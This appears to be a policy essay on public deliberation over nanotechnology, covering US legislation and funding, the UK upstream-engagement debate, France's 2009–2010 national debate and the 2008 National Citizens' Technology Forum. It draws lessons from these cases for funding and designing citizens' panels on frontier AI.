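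In July 2024 the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office held a one-day workshop in Washington on social science and the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The office reported in *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024) that ten invited social scientists gave short talks and then joined federal officials and interested members of the public in small groups. Upstream engagement was among the ideas that came out of the workshop, more than twenty years after Congress had asked for regular public discussions. When the office looked back over the initiative's social science, it singled out the two university centres as an achievement.

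The clause on citizens' panels and consensus conferences remains in force. Its wording is unchanged in the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023), which includes amendments up to December 2022, although Congress had by then amended the schedules for the programme's strategic plan and outside reviews. A legal basis can therefore last for decades, but it has little effect when nobody has the money or the duty to act on it.

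### A law that asked for speed as well

Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, sorted the Act's eleven activities by purpose. Seven deal with research, training and facilities. Three are economic and aim to secure American leadership, raise competitiveness, and accelerate private companies' use of nanotechnology. Only one deals with society, and it contains the public-input clause. Fisher and Mahajan concluded that Congress appeared to have prescribed both speed and reflection without deciding which should take priority.

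Fisher and Mahajan also noticed that the Act requires officials to make sure social concerns are "considered" during development, but leaves open who should consider them, to what end and with what authority. The programme could arguably have complied even if ethicists worked separately from the engineers developing the technology. Fisher and Mahajan called the requirement to integrate social and technical research the radical part of the Act, and they knew of no earlier federal technology programme that had built social questions into the detailed technical work.

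Writing two years after the Act, they thought it could go either way. Officials might use it to bring in a more careful kind of research, or as rhetoric that made social research a sideshow while the technology moved quickly past a wary public. The defeat of the 5 percent proposal suggested the second outcome. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, had suggested the first when he called the social provisions "heavy machinery" on the day Bush signed the Act.

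Public input on nanotechnology was later closer to a side activity. Efforts to integrate social research with laboratory science did better, because the National Science Foundation paid people at Arizona State University to do that work in laboratories.

The Act's aims of developing nanotechnology quickly and consulting the public do not necessarily contradict each other. Most work on nanotechnology raised no question that deserved a citizens' panel, and a programme can move fast on computer chips while taking more time over particles in food. The aims conflict when a particular decision would have to wait for the public's answer, and the Act has no rule for that case. A law on frontier AI would need one because the pressure for speed is greater. It could name the decisions that must wait for a panel, such as publishing the weights of a model above some level of capability, and set a deadline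 for the panel's answer.

### The 2009 Senate bill

In July 2009 John Kerry and four other senators introduced a bill that would have fixed much of this. Section 11 of the U.S. Senate's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2009* (2009), which dealt entirely with deliberative public input, would have given the Coordination Office's director six months to start a series of national discussions. The table compares the bill with the 2003 Act.

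| | 2003 Act | 2009 bill |
|---|---|---|
| How many discussions | "Regular and ongoing", with no minimum | At least two forums in 18 months, one large and one small, then at least one a year |
| Who takes part | Not specified | People of varied age, region, income, ethnicity and education, with representatives of organised groups |
| Money | None reserved | $2 million, on top of the office's normal funds |
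| Reporting | Spending on social concerns as a whole | A report to Congress within a year of each forum, with a report that the small forum's members had approved |
| Check on influence | The Council must consider recommendations | Outside reviewers also judge how well the programme used the public's input |

The sponsors included safeguards against panels being ignored. Members of the small forum would have had to approve their own report, so officials could not have left out an awkward conclusion. Outside reviewers would have assessed whether the results reached the people making decisions.

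The bill still had gaps. It would not have required agencies to reply to recommendations, accept them or give reasons for refusing them. The director would have had to include industry, unions and campaign groups in the forums alongside ordinary citizens, and professional advocates can easily dominate people who are new to a subject. A year is also a long time to wait for a report, and would be far too long given the pace of AI releases.

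The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and none of it became law. Members introduced bills to renew the 2003 Act in that Congress, the previous one and the one that began in 2013, but none was enacted, according to the Congressional Research Service. These bills covered the whole initiative, so we can infer little from their failure about whether senators objected to public forums. But it does show the risk of putting deliberation into a large reauthorisation bill, since the provisions for deliberation fail if the bill does.

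### A small share of the research budget

Colvin and Sherman's 5 percent followed the example of the Human Genome Project, whose American funders spent between 3 and 5 percent of their budgets on ELSI research. The model is appealing because nobody has to argue for the money each year, it grows with the science, and the people who benefit from the research pay for studying its consequences. Five percent of the $2.36 billion that the House approved for three years would have been $118 million.

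Funding for studies and meetings is not enough unless someone with power is also obliged to read the results. The genome project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) was guaranteed a share of the project's budget, a guarantee that nanotechnology work never got, but critics including Guston and Sarewitz still thought it had little connection to decisions. Winner had ELSI in mind when he told Congress not to set up a nanotechnology ethics programme that was cut off from research and policy.

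Because there was no set-aside, the National Science Foundation chose how much to spend. In 2005 it gave four universities five-year grants totalling $14.3 million, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006). Arizona State University received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million, each to set up a Center for Nanotechnology in Society. Harvard received $1.7 million for a database of nanotechnology researchers and their patents, and the University of South Carolina $1.4 million to study the images people use to communicate about the field. W. Patrick McCray, a historian at the Santa Barbara centre, reasoned that since the government was spending a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, "maybe you ought to look at it".

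The foundation renewed both centres in 2010 for another five years. Arizona State received $6.5 million (Arizona State University, *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*). Santa Barbara received almost $6.1 million, nearly 21 percent more than its first grant (UC Santa Barbara, *UCSB To Receive $6 Million Renewal Grant*).

The four grants add up to $23.8 million over ten years. The initiative spent about $16.26 billion in fiscal years 2006 to 2015, by the Congressional Research Service's yearly totals, without counting a one-off $511 million from the economic stimulus of 2009. The centres' share was therefore

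23.8 ÷ 16,260 ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.15 percent.

The centres received roughly 0.15 percent of the initiative's total. This comparison is a little harsh, because the National Science Foundation alone paid for the centres, while the total includes defence, energy and health agencies. The centres received about 0.56 percent of the foundation's own nanotechnology spending, which was $4.2 billion in the same decade. Both shares are far below 5 percent, which would have been about $813 million across the initiative, or 34 times what the centres received.

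### Education counted as social research

The government's own tables suggest a higher figure. The National Science and Technology Council reported spending on "education and societal dimensions" each year, which came to $260 million from 2007 to 2012, or about 2.5 percent of the initiative's total. A reader could mistake this for a set-aside like the genome project's.

Much of the money went to activities other than public deliberation. The budget category combined teaching in schools and universities with research on ethical, legal and social questions, and the National Science and Technology Council did not report the two separately in its yearly totals. In 2008 the combined figure was $37.7 million, of which the National Science Foundation spent $35.9 million. The foundation also ran separate nanotechnology networks for science museums and for teaching in schools and universities.

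Social research on nanotechnology took between 0.2 and 2.4 percent of the initiative's spending in 2008. The lower figure counts only the four-university network, which cost about $2.9 million a year, or 7.6 percent of the combined category that year. It leaves out the foundation's separate grants to individual researchers. The upper figure counts the whole category. The true share was probably much nearer the lower figure, because the category also had to cover many classrooms and museums.

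| Spending | Amount | Share of the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Two centres, fiscal years 2006–15 | $23.8 million | 0.15% |
| Education and social research together, 2007–12 | $260 million | 2.5% |
| Forums under the 2009 bill | $2 million | 0.1% of one year (2010) |
| The defeated 5 percent, applied to 2006–15 | $813 million | 5% |

The 2009 bill would have cleared up the confusion by requiring the Coordination Office to publish a database of every project, with its funding, and to group the projects in this category under formal education, informal education, public outreach, and ethical, legal and social issues. Instead the figures became harder to find. The government reorganised its budget categories in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service's tables have no line for education and societal dimensions from fiscal year 2013 onwards. Anyone who commissions deliberation on AI should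 ask for a separate budget line from the start, because otherwise an official can make a token sum look adequate by adding the cost of school visits to it.

### Steady money from an interested sponsor

The two centres had more time than most public engagement projects get. With ten years of funding, Arizona State could appoint 14 team leaders from 11 academic disciplines, build working relationships with the university's scientists, and train graduate students. An organiser with a one-year contract spends much of it hiring people and persuading scientists to take part, and when it ends the staff leave with their experience.

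The National Science Foundation, however, had a stake in the subject, as one of the country's largest funders of nanotechnology. Mihail Roco, its senior adviser on the field and an architect of the national initiative, also explained the centres to the press. Neither centre appears to have come under pressure to soften its findings, and the foundation renewed both. Any influence would be subtler, because a centre that needs a second grant has little reason to ask whether the research programme should go ahead at all. When Arizona State won its renewal, Guston said the biggest question was how far its approach could go in "assuring the responsible development of nanotechnologies". Responsible development was already one of the initiative's four official goals, so the centre was working within the sponsor's aims.

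Universities also have their own measures of success, such as publications, doctoral students and further grants, and the centres delivered these. Santa Barbara's plans for 2010 to 2015 included research on how the public and experts perceive risk, on Chinese industrial policy, on patents and publications, and on the history of microelectronics. Some of this work was useful to people designing public engagement, and one of the centre's research groups studied ways of doing it. But a historian of microelectronics has no particular reason to get citizens' recommendations to officials before a budget deadline, and nobody at either centre had that as their main job.

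The second grants ran out and the Arizona centre closed in 2016, a year for which President Barack Obama had requested $1.5 billion for nanotechnology research. The law did not tie funding for the centres to the research budget. At the 2024 workshop, the Coordination Office spoke of "reinvigorating networks" between the initiative and social scientists. Few of the ten invited experts specialised in nanotechnology, partly because the office wanted to attract new people.

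A fixed percentage would have prevented this ending, but the money it provided would have fallen with the initiative's budget, which shrank by 22 percent between 2010 and 2015. Public concern doesn't follow the research budget, and may well peak when spending on the basic science has started to fall and products are reaching the shops. A minimum sum in dollars, with a percentage on top, would be safer.

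### Who should pay for deliberation on frontier AI

*A public set-aside* would copy the genome model. Suppose that a government spends $3 billion a year on AI research, which is the right order of magnitude for the US government in the mid-2020s. The nanotechnology centres' 0.15 percent would come to $4.5 million a year, and 5 percent to $150 million. The sponsors of the 2009 bill thought $2 million was enough to start a national series of forums, so even after inflation, $4.5 million a year should pay for some regular public deliberation, provided that universities do not absorb it for general research.

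A set-aside makes organisers independent of companies but not of the government, which may be promoting AI as eagerly as it promoted nanotechnology. Legislators could reduce this dependence by giving the money to a body outside the research agencies, such as a parliamentary office, and by fixing the amount for several years. A set-aside also suits publicly funded research better than frontier AI, which private companies fund.

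A levy on AI developers could fund public deliberation. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put $410 billion into capital projects in 2025, and a levy of 0.15 percent on that spending would raise about $600 million a year. That is 25 times what the two nanotechnology centres received in a decade, and far more than anyone could sensibly spend on citizens' panels. Raising $10 million a year would take only about $24 from every million dollars of capital spending. Capital spending is a crude base, and legislators would probably do better to charge each company according to what it spends on training its largest models.

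Because a levy is compulsory, a company cannot withdraw its money when a panel says something unwelcome. The need to renew the levy can still make the body it funds dependent on the companies. American drug companies have paid fees to their regulator since 1992. Congress renews the fees every five years after the regulator has negotiated with the industry, and critics have long complained that this makes the regulator too attentive to the companies. A levy for deliberation should go to a body that neither negotiates the rate nor regulates the firms.

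A company can also pay for a panel itself, as some AI companies have. This is the quickest route and, unlike the others, it lets the company act on the recommendations without waiting for a law. It is also the least independent, because the company can choose a harmless question, keep the report private or cancel the next round. A contract can prevent some of this by requiring the company to hand over the full cost in advance, let an outside organiser choose the members and witnesses, agree to publication whatever the result, and reply in writing by a set date. If a company refuses those terms, the exercise is closer to market research than to public deliberation.

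Philanthropic foundations have no product to sell and can move faster than a legislature. But many of the donors interested in AI made their money in technology, and some hold strong views about whether AI threatens human survival or should advance as quickly as possible. Organisers should disclose who funds a panel and keep donors out of the choice of question and experts. The bigger difficulty is that a foundation cannot make a government or a company respond to a panel, however good it is. The Arizona centre had this problem in 2008, when it ran a national forum that no agency had asked for. Philanthropy is therefore best suited to funding pilots and independent evaluations of panels commissioned by others.

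The strongest option for a standing programme on frontier AI appears to be a small levy, written into law, that funds a body answerable to the legislature. It would also take the longest to pass. In the meantime, a government could adopt most of the 2009 bill's section on public input for a few million dollars a year and add the duty to reply that the senators left out.

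## Choosing when to ask the public and what to ask

An organiser who has a mandate and a budget must still choose when to hold a deliberation and what to ask. Most scholars who wrote about nanotechnology and the public argued for asking early. Some early discussions gave participants little to judge, while the largest debate, in France, opened after the government had committed much of the funding.

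### The case for asking early

In 2003 the British government ran GM Nation?, a national debate on genetically modified crops. It came after years of open conflict. In *Moving engagement “upstream”?*, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) reported that many people at the public events had made up their minds beforehand. They thought engagement this late easily becomes token, because companies and governments have already made the choices that matter.

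James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued for earlier public discussion in *See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos that helped to popularise upstream engagement. They wanted the public to question the aims of research as well as its risks. Wilsdon's questions included why a society should want this technology rather than another, who needs it, who owns it, who benefits, and who will take responsibility if things go wrong.

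Some supporters of public dialogue believe that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, some hope that consultation will make decisions easier to accept, and others expect it to produce better decisions. The last of these is the best reason to start early, because if nobody raises a concern while experts are still defining the problem, all their later analysis may leave it out.

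An official inquiry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. The government had asked two national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to study the risks and social effects of nanotechnology. Their working group of 15 included an ethicist, a prominent environmentalist and a representative of the National Consumer Council, alongside scientists and engineers. Their July 2004 report made 21 recommendations, including a properly funded public dialogue. The academies wanted the debate to start at once, while it could still "inform key decisions" and before opinion polarised (Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon, 2006, *Governing at the Nanoscale*).

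The academies believed that it was still early enough in nanotechnology's development to consult the public. Governments had not yet made many of the big funding decisions, the more radical effects were hypothetical, and few people in Britain had heard of the subject.

That last point makes early consultation possible but also difficult. The working group commissioned a survey and two workshops, which gave different results. In the survey, people who could say what nanotechnology was were mostly favourable towards it. In the workshops, where people heard an explanation and questioned a scientist, they were enthusiastic but also worried about long-term risks and control. When people have no settled opinion, the format and the briefing can strongly influence their answers.

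### What the British inquiry changed

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people about the inquiry between August 2004 and January 2005. The interviewees included scientists, campaigners, academics and officials, but no members of the public. Pidgeon had sat on the working group, so he was partly studying his own work.

Several interviewees had expected a whitewash. One campaigner suspected that ministers had handed the subject to a trusted body to bury it. Most of the sceptics changed their minds when they saw who was in the working group or read what it had written. The inquiry also drew in the National Consumer Council, which had never looked at nanotechnology before, and Friends of the Earth, which had done little on it.

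In early 2005 the government accepted the recommendation for a public dialogue, but its reply never used the word "upstream". The academies had also asked for a standing group of outside interests to spot problems with new technologies early. The government pointed instead to a new horizon-scanning centre inside its own science office, and gave nobody outside government a place in deciding what to do next.

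The interviewees disagreed about the purpose of early dialogue. A nanoscientist from the working group said that new technologies "need public acceptance otherwise they just won't take off". An academic worried that early dialogue might become a way to manipulate people by telling them that they had had their say and everything was now all right. A campaigner saw no sign that anyone in authority meant to change anything as a result.

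Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon concluded that officials, who in the 1980s had blamed opposition on the public's ignorance of science, might now use too little engagement as their excuse. Asking early leaves more decisions open but doesn't make anyone listen to the answers. A sponsor also has to choose between letting the public influence research and using the discussion to influence the public, since people will soon notice if the sponsor tries to do both.

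### Judging products that did not exist

Kearnes and colleagues ran one of the first British experiments in upstream engagement. They held five focus groups that each met twice, and brought 12 members of the public together with 12 nanoscientists at the Natural History Museum in London on 5 November 2005. The day went well, and one scientist was pleased that the public kept returning to the questions of responsibility that he worried about outside work.

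But nobody was waiting to use the results in a decision, and there were few products to discuss. The organisers of such a meeting have to describe possible futures themselves, and in doing so they set much of the framing. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon doubted that methods designed for familiar technologies would work in these conditions and called for case studies to find out.

Nordmann, the philosopher who criticised ethical debate about distant futures, thought that the problem went deeper. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how a speaker begins with "if", supposing that a technology might become possible, then draws a consequence that demands attention now, and by the end of the sentence treats the possibility as a fact. For example, people who accept that science might extend human life indefinitely can go on to say that anyone who objects to the research is complicit in murder, although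 nobody has shown that the research could work. Nordmann found the same mistake in a newspaper article by Wilsdon, which moved human enhancement from science fiction to the laboratory and the marketplace in half a sentence.

Nordmann thought this harmful for several reasons. Ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the present. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, gave the example of ethicists who debated mind-reading devices while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease and which could alter a patient's mood or personality. Debating promised technologies also makes the promises more credible. And by the time a transforming technology arrives, the people who live with it will have different values, so judging it for them now is paternalistic.

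He also objected that enthusiasts reversed the burden of proof. People who warn about global warming have to produce evidence of a trend, but people who predict enhanced humans ask sceptics to show that human enhancement can't happen. Nordmann wanted to ask why we should accept this promise now, rather than what the future will bring.

He would advise organisers to put programmes and promises before the public as proposals. People can say whether they would like the world that a research programme describes without believing that it will come about. He developed the point in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, a criticism of anticipatory governance itself. Firefighters and pilots prepare for the unexpected, he wrote, but they train for kinds of accident that have already happened. People who focus too much on imagined futures can miss what already exists. His example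 was fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers because they were watching for new energy technologies.

The argument about scarce attention is the most useful to an organiser, because a panel has only a few days and time spent on a remote scenario can't be spent on other topics. The charge of paternalism is weaker, because governments that build railways or store nuclear waste also have to decide for people whose values will differ from theirs.

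Later developments have weakened some of Nordmann's examples. He mocked the minutes of a workshop on brain implants, which noted that patients' transmission rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and extrapolated to the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two research teams in California reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the pace of conversation. He also listed the growing agency of machines among the speculative futures, but AI systems that act on their users' behalf are now ordinary products.

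Nordmann could fairly reply that the guess was only lucky, and that nobody had good evidence in 2007. His comparison with global warming suggests that panels should spend their time on trends that people can measure in existing systems. A panel could reasonably discuss the growing amount of work that AI agents do without supervision, but it would struggle to say anything useful about daily life a century after machines surpass people at everything.

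### Scenarios as practice in judgement

Defenders of anticipatory governance replied that Nordmann had mistaken their purpose. Urueña (2022) collected several replies in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* Cynthia Selin, who studies how people use ideas of the future, thought Nordmann lacked the background in her field to know how varied its methods were. Simone van der Burg described scenarios as a way to keep people from deciding blindly. Marianne Boenink said they train practical wisdom, the ability to assess a particular situation and judge what would be best. Guston warned that an "ethical ostrich" that looks only at the present may help perpetuate present injustices.

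Both sides accept that people can train for surprises, but they disagree about which ones. Flight instructors can use a simulator to teach the right response to engine failure because engines have failed before, but a scenario can't teach the right response to an unprecedented technology because nobody knows what it is. Such a scenario may still help people notice who would gain or lose, or discover that they disagree about something they had taken for granted.

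Urueña distinguished four ways of using a picture of the future, which he called modes of anticipation. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Mode | How people use the picture | What a panel on AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivist | As a forecast to prepare for | Hear an estimate of job losses and propose help for workers |
| Strategic | As a target to reach or avoid | Take a government's goal for AI in schools and advise on the steps towards it |
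| Exploratory | As one of several possibilities | Compare different accounts of how hospitals might use AI |
| Critical-hermeneutic | As evidence about the people who produced it | Ask who wrote a company's forecast, what it assumes and who gains if people believe it |

Urueña says that supporters of anticipatory governance reject the predictivist mode and are wary of the strategic one, and he thinks Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to those two modes. The Arizona centre wrote exploratory scenes for its 2008 forum. The critical mode is very close to Nordmann's own question about why anyone should accept a promise, so the two sides disagree less than their polemics suggest.

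There is still no good evidence that scenarios improve judgement. Urueña himself noted that researchers have often monitored poorly what people learn from such exercises. An organiser could test the claim by comparing how two similar groups reason about an unfamiliar case, one that has worked with scenarios and one that has read only factual briefings. Until someone does this, critical reading of real documents is the safer choice. AI companies publish plans, forecasts and safety policies, which a panel can question without anyone having to write scenarios.

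### The French national debate of 2009–2010

On 31 May 2006, the French prime minister announced a great public debate on nanotechnology (ministerial answer, Assemblée nationale). It opened more than three years later. In between, the government held national talks on environmental policy, the Grenelle de l'environnement, where a working group on health proposed a narrower debate on controlling the potential risks of nanomaterials (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *La France va débattre des nanotechnologies*). By the time seven ministries signed the formal request in February 2009, the subject had grown to cover the development and regulation of nanotechnology as a whole (Bottero, Grognet and Laurent 2010, *Nanotechnologies*). Parliament also wrote the debate into an environmental law that year (Assemblée nationale).

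The ministries gave the job to the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP), a standing body that mostly organises debates on ports, roads and pipelines. It appointed a special commission under Jean Bergougnoux, a former head of the state electricity company. Bergougnoux explained the state's motives in *Discuter avant qu’il ne soit trop tard*, published in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. After Chernobyl, asbestos and GM crops, he said, the state no longer wanted people to be able to say that it ignored their opinions when taking decisions.

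The commission planned meetings in 17 towns between 15 October 2009 and 24 February 2010 (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Un site et des réunions dans 17 villes*, 2009). It hoped for 10,000 to 15,000 participants, but 3,216 came (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *La balle dans le camp de l’État*, 2010).

Protesters caused part of the shortfall. The best-known opponents were Pièces et Main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that had fought nanotechnology since 2003. In *Révélations* (Pièces et Main d'œuvre, 2010), the group summed up its case with a slogan it attributed to sociologists at France Telecom: "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" (to make people take part is to make them accept). The commission cancelled the meetings in Lille and Grenoble because of disruption. By the activists' count, it cancelled half of the 17 meetings.

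When protesters stopped a meeting, the speakers moved to another room and carried on over the internet, where viewers could send in questions. Some audience members who stayed to watch on a large screen felt they should have priority over people at home because they had made the effort to come. The commission moved the last three meetings, in Montpellier, Nantes and Paris, entirely online, which critics mocked as a debate without a public. Activists reported searches at the door and armed plain-clothes police in the hall. Friends of the Earth withdrew after 11 meetings, and the Greens, who had welcomed the debate at first, eventually called it late and truncated.

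The activists put the cost at €3 million, which would be about €930 for each person who attended. The CNDP's *Rapport d'activité 2009 ⁄ 2010* (2010) gives no total for this debate, but says that a public debate typically costs its sponsor about €1 million, plus about €60,000 for the commission.

The activists mainly argued that the government had already decided. It had backed Minatec, a large nanotechnology campus in Grenoble, and launched a national programme called Nano-Innov shortly before the debate began. Philippe Deslandes, the president of the CNDP, largely agreed. He wrote in its annual report that these decisions made the essential question, whether France should develop nanotechnology in this way, seem outdated or already settled. He added that the public had been informed more than invited to debate.

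Deslandes judged this against the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions that France had joined. It requires governments to consult the public while all options are still open and people can have a real influence. The CNDP was facing the same complaint over a proposed nuclear reactor at Penly, in Normandy, which the government already took for granted in its investment plan. The CNDP ordered an extra expert study of alternative energy policies so that participants could compare them with the reactor.

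The activists were right about the timing, but their slogan fits the results less well. Participants were astonished to learn that more than 1,000 products containing manufactured nanoparticles were already on sale, and that toxicology received only 3 percent of nanotechnology programme budgets. They demanded labelling, product tracing, more toxicity research and a share in governing the technology, and some wanted a moratorium. When the activists stopped meetings, they silenced people who had come to ask difficult questions.

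The commission delivered its report on 13 April 2010. The government replied 18 months later, in a joint statement by several ministries dated 27 October 2011 according to Inf’OGM, a French news service critical of GM crops. French law required the sponsor of an ordinary project, such as a port, to publish its decision within three months after a debate, but ministries that put a general policy to debate had no clear duty to report back until parliament added one in July 2010.

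The ministries promised research on toxicity, better protection for exposed people and a public information website, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le gouvernement s'engage*. They ruled out a moratorium on sales in the meantime. France opened a compulsory register of nanomaterials in 2013, which partly met the demand for tracing, but it had already committed to one in the 2009 law that provided for the debate. The debate may have helped keep France to that commitment.

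Further public discussion was slow to come. According to UP' Magazine's *3829 nanoproduits comment éclairer les consommateurs*, a citizens' association did the work that led to NanoRESP, a later forum for companies and associations, while the government hesitated.

### A narrow subject and a wide question

The organisers and the activists gave opposite explanations for what happened in France. Deslandes thought the subject was too broad. The public was unsure what "nanotechnology" meant, and people came to learn rather than to argue. He recommended a tighter subject and an information campaign beforehand. The activists thought the discussion was too narrow. They complained that the commission had divided it into safe themes and prepared 147 questions in advance, but never asked why anyone needed these technologies, why these and not others, or who profited. Their questions are almost the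 same as those Wilsdon listed in 2004.

Both criticisms can be right, because the breadth of a subject is separate from the breadth of the questions people can ask about it. The French debate had a very broad subject, from odour-free socks to medical research, but the most important question about it had already been settled. An organiser should choose a narrow subject and let people ask anything about it. "Should the state pay for Nano-Innov, and who would gain?" would have been a better question than "What are the general options for nanotechnology?"

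Nordmann and Rip similarly asked ethicists to separate "nanotechnology", with its talk of a new industrial revolution, from the many individual nanotechnologies. Antibacterial surfaces raise different questions from smaller computer chips, and scientists can answer for work they recognise as their own.

One British academic interviewed by Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon saw the subject's breadth as an advantage. The academic thought the real debate was about how a democracy chooses its technologies, and that a vague subject helped to bring this out. This may work in a seminar or a book, but it leaves participants in a public deliberation with no one to address, since no minister is responsible for technology in general.

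Organisers can legitimately ask the public "How should this be done?" if somebody with authority has already decided that it should be done. For example, a parliament that has voted to build a research centre may ask citizens how to run it. The organiser then has to tell participants who made that decision and when, because people who expect to discuss whether to build the centre will feel cheated, as they did in France. "Should this be done, and who gains?" is the more valuable question, but asking it is honest only if the commissioning body could accept the answer "no".

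For offshore wind farms, the CNDP proposed one debate for each stretch of coast on whether to build them and for what purpose, and then a smaller consultation on the details of each project. A government could do the same for AI by holding one citizens' assembly on whether to permit a kind of use, such as automated decisions on welfare payments, and then a shorter consultation on each system. This would avoid repeating the debate about principles each time an agency bought a new system.

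### A test for an AI panel's question

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon warned against picturing a whole technology as a stream moving from early to late, because society and technology keep shaping each other along the way. An organiser needs to know whether a particular decision is still open. In France in 2009, long after Minatec, the government still had not decided how much to spend on toxicology or what to put on labels, and participants gave their clearest answers on those subjects.

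A good question for an AI panel therefore needs a specific decision, a named person or body responsible for it, a date and options that are still open. The table applies these conditions to the French debate and to a hypothetical question about frontier AI.

| Condition | The French debate | A question that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision | None; the subject was nanotechnology in general | Must a company pass an outside safety test before it publishes the weights of a highly capable model? |
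| Named owner | Seven ministries jointly | The minister who will sign the rule |
| Date | No fixed date for a decision | The day on which the minister must put the rule to parliament |
| Options still open | Minatec and Nano-Innov under way; labelling and toxicology budgets undecided | A ban, a test or no rule, with no draft agreed |

To check that the options are still open, the organiser should look at what the owner has already done. Signed contracts, new staff, announced budgets and promises to other governments all make it harder to change course. It also helps to ask the owner what would happen the day after the panel said no. If the answer is vague, the organiser can limit the question to what is still open and give participants a list of the decisions already made and who made them.

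Timing matters more for AI than it did for nanotechnology. A French public debate took about a year from preparation to report, which is too long for a decision about a single AI model. A panel should therefore consider a rule that will apply to many models. The organiser should plan backwards from the date of the decision and leave the decision-maker enough time to read the report. If there isn't enough time, it is better to use a smaller panel or postpone the decision than to deliver the report after the decision has been made.

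Some popular subjects fail the test as they stand, such as "What should we do about AI?", which has no owner. Campaigners have proposed an assembly on the pace of AI development, but a government would first need to say which powers it was prepared to use, such as licences for large training runs. A university or foundation can still hold a discussion without an owner to find out which questions matter to people, provided it tells participants that nobody has agreed to act on the answer.

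Before recruiting anyone, the organiser should ask the owner to sign a single page that states the decision, the date and the options. An owner who refuses is probably looking for publicity or reassurance, and the organiser should turn down the commission.

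## Recruiting, informing and running a citizens' panel

The best-documented American example of a citizens' panel is the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, which the Arizona State centre ran with researchers at North Carolina State University. Its organisers, local facilitators and observers all wrote about it, and they disagree about how well it went.

### How the forum worked

The panellists discussed human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to give people new or greater abilities. As Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, explained, universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California each recruited a panel through newspaper and internet advertisements. The six panels came to 74 people. Each panel went through the same steps:

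1. Members filled in a questionnaire and received a 61-page background document.
2. They met for a weekend at their own site to discuss the document and raise concerns.
3. On nine weekday evenings, all six panels joined a two-hour online session, where they typed questions to one another and to five experts.
4. They met for a second weekend and wrote a report that every member could accept. Then they filled in a second questionnaire.

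The online sessions were an American addition to the Danish consensus conference, because few people can cross a continent for a meeting.

Researchers at the Arizona centre wrote the background document. Two outsiders checked drafts for accuracy, balance and clarity. One was a project manager from the Danish Board of Technology, which developed the consensus conference, and the other was the director of a Washington project on nanotechnology policy. The document included fictional scenes of the future. In one, a chip in the skull loads information into the wearer's brain overnight. In another, a company tracks individuals through a city by reading the DNA in its sewage.

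Taking part required 42 to 46 hours in a month, not counting reading. This covered four weekend days of six or seven hours each and the online sessions. The organisers paid $500 to each person who finished, or about $11 to $12 an hour, and paid each expert $1,000 for one online session. The timetable probably mattered more than the money, since anyone who worked evenings or weekends would have found it hard to attend.

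### Why some accounts give 86 participants

Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, counted all 86 people who took part, while the organisers counted only the 74 who finished, so about one person in seven dropped out.

*Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011), by the political scientist who ran the forum's questionnaires, gives a fuller breakdown of participation. More than 350 people applied and the organisers chose 89. Four missed the first meeting and 12 did not complete the second questionnaire, which left at most 73 people whose answers Cobb could compare. (Cobb's totals are one lower than those in other accounts, and nobody has explained the difference.) The people missing from the comparison were nearly all white, and they were richer and better educated than the rest, so their absence left a group slightly closer to the country's population in make-up.

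### Who answered the advertisement

Hamlett and colleagues described the panellists as roughly representative, though somewhat more liberal and educated than the public. The panel matched the country well on sex, age and the share of white members, but differed greatly in politics and education. The table shows how many of the 74 seats each group held, and how many it would have held on a panel that matched the country. Republicans, for example, held about 7 seats (9 percent) and would have held 20 (27 percent).

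| Group | Share of public | Share of panel | Seats held | Seats on a matched panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 27% | 9% | 7 | 20 |
| Democrats | 36% | 44% | 33 | 27 |
| Conservatives | 36% | 14% | 10 | 27 |
| Attended graduate school | 9% | 31% | 23 | 7 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 7% | 5 | 11 |

The seat numbers are approximate, because the percentages appear to describe the 89 people first chosen.

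The organisers tried to attract more applicants who were not Democrats and failed. It isn't clear how hard their task was. Hamlett and colleagues reported that 11 percent of applicants were Republicans, which would be about 39 people, but Cobb wrote that only 11 Republicans applied. The organisers could in principle have filled 20 seats from 39 Republican applicants, but not from 11.

The recruitment method explains much of this. *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) reports that the advertisement was headed "Paid participants needed for university research project". At one site, at least half the panel came from a university's existing list of people willing to take part in paid research. Recruiters had little time, and some sites had so few applicants that they accepted everyone.

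The organisers meant to exclude anyone who worked for a business involved in the technology or belonged to a campaign group with a public position on it. But 14 of the people they chose said their employer was involved in it, and one was an active campaigner. Another panellist identified as a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits. The local organisers seem to have been unsure whether they or the national organisers were supposed to screen people out.

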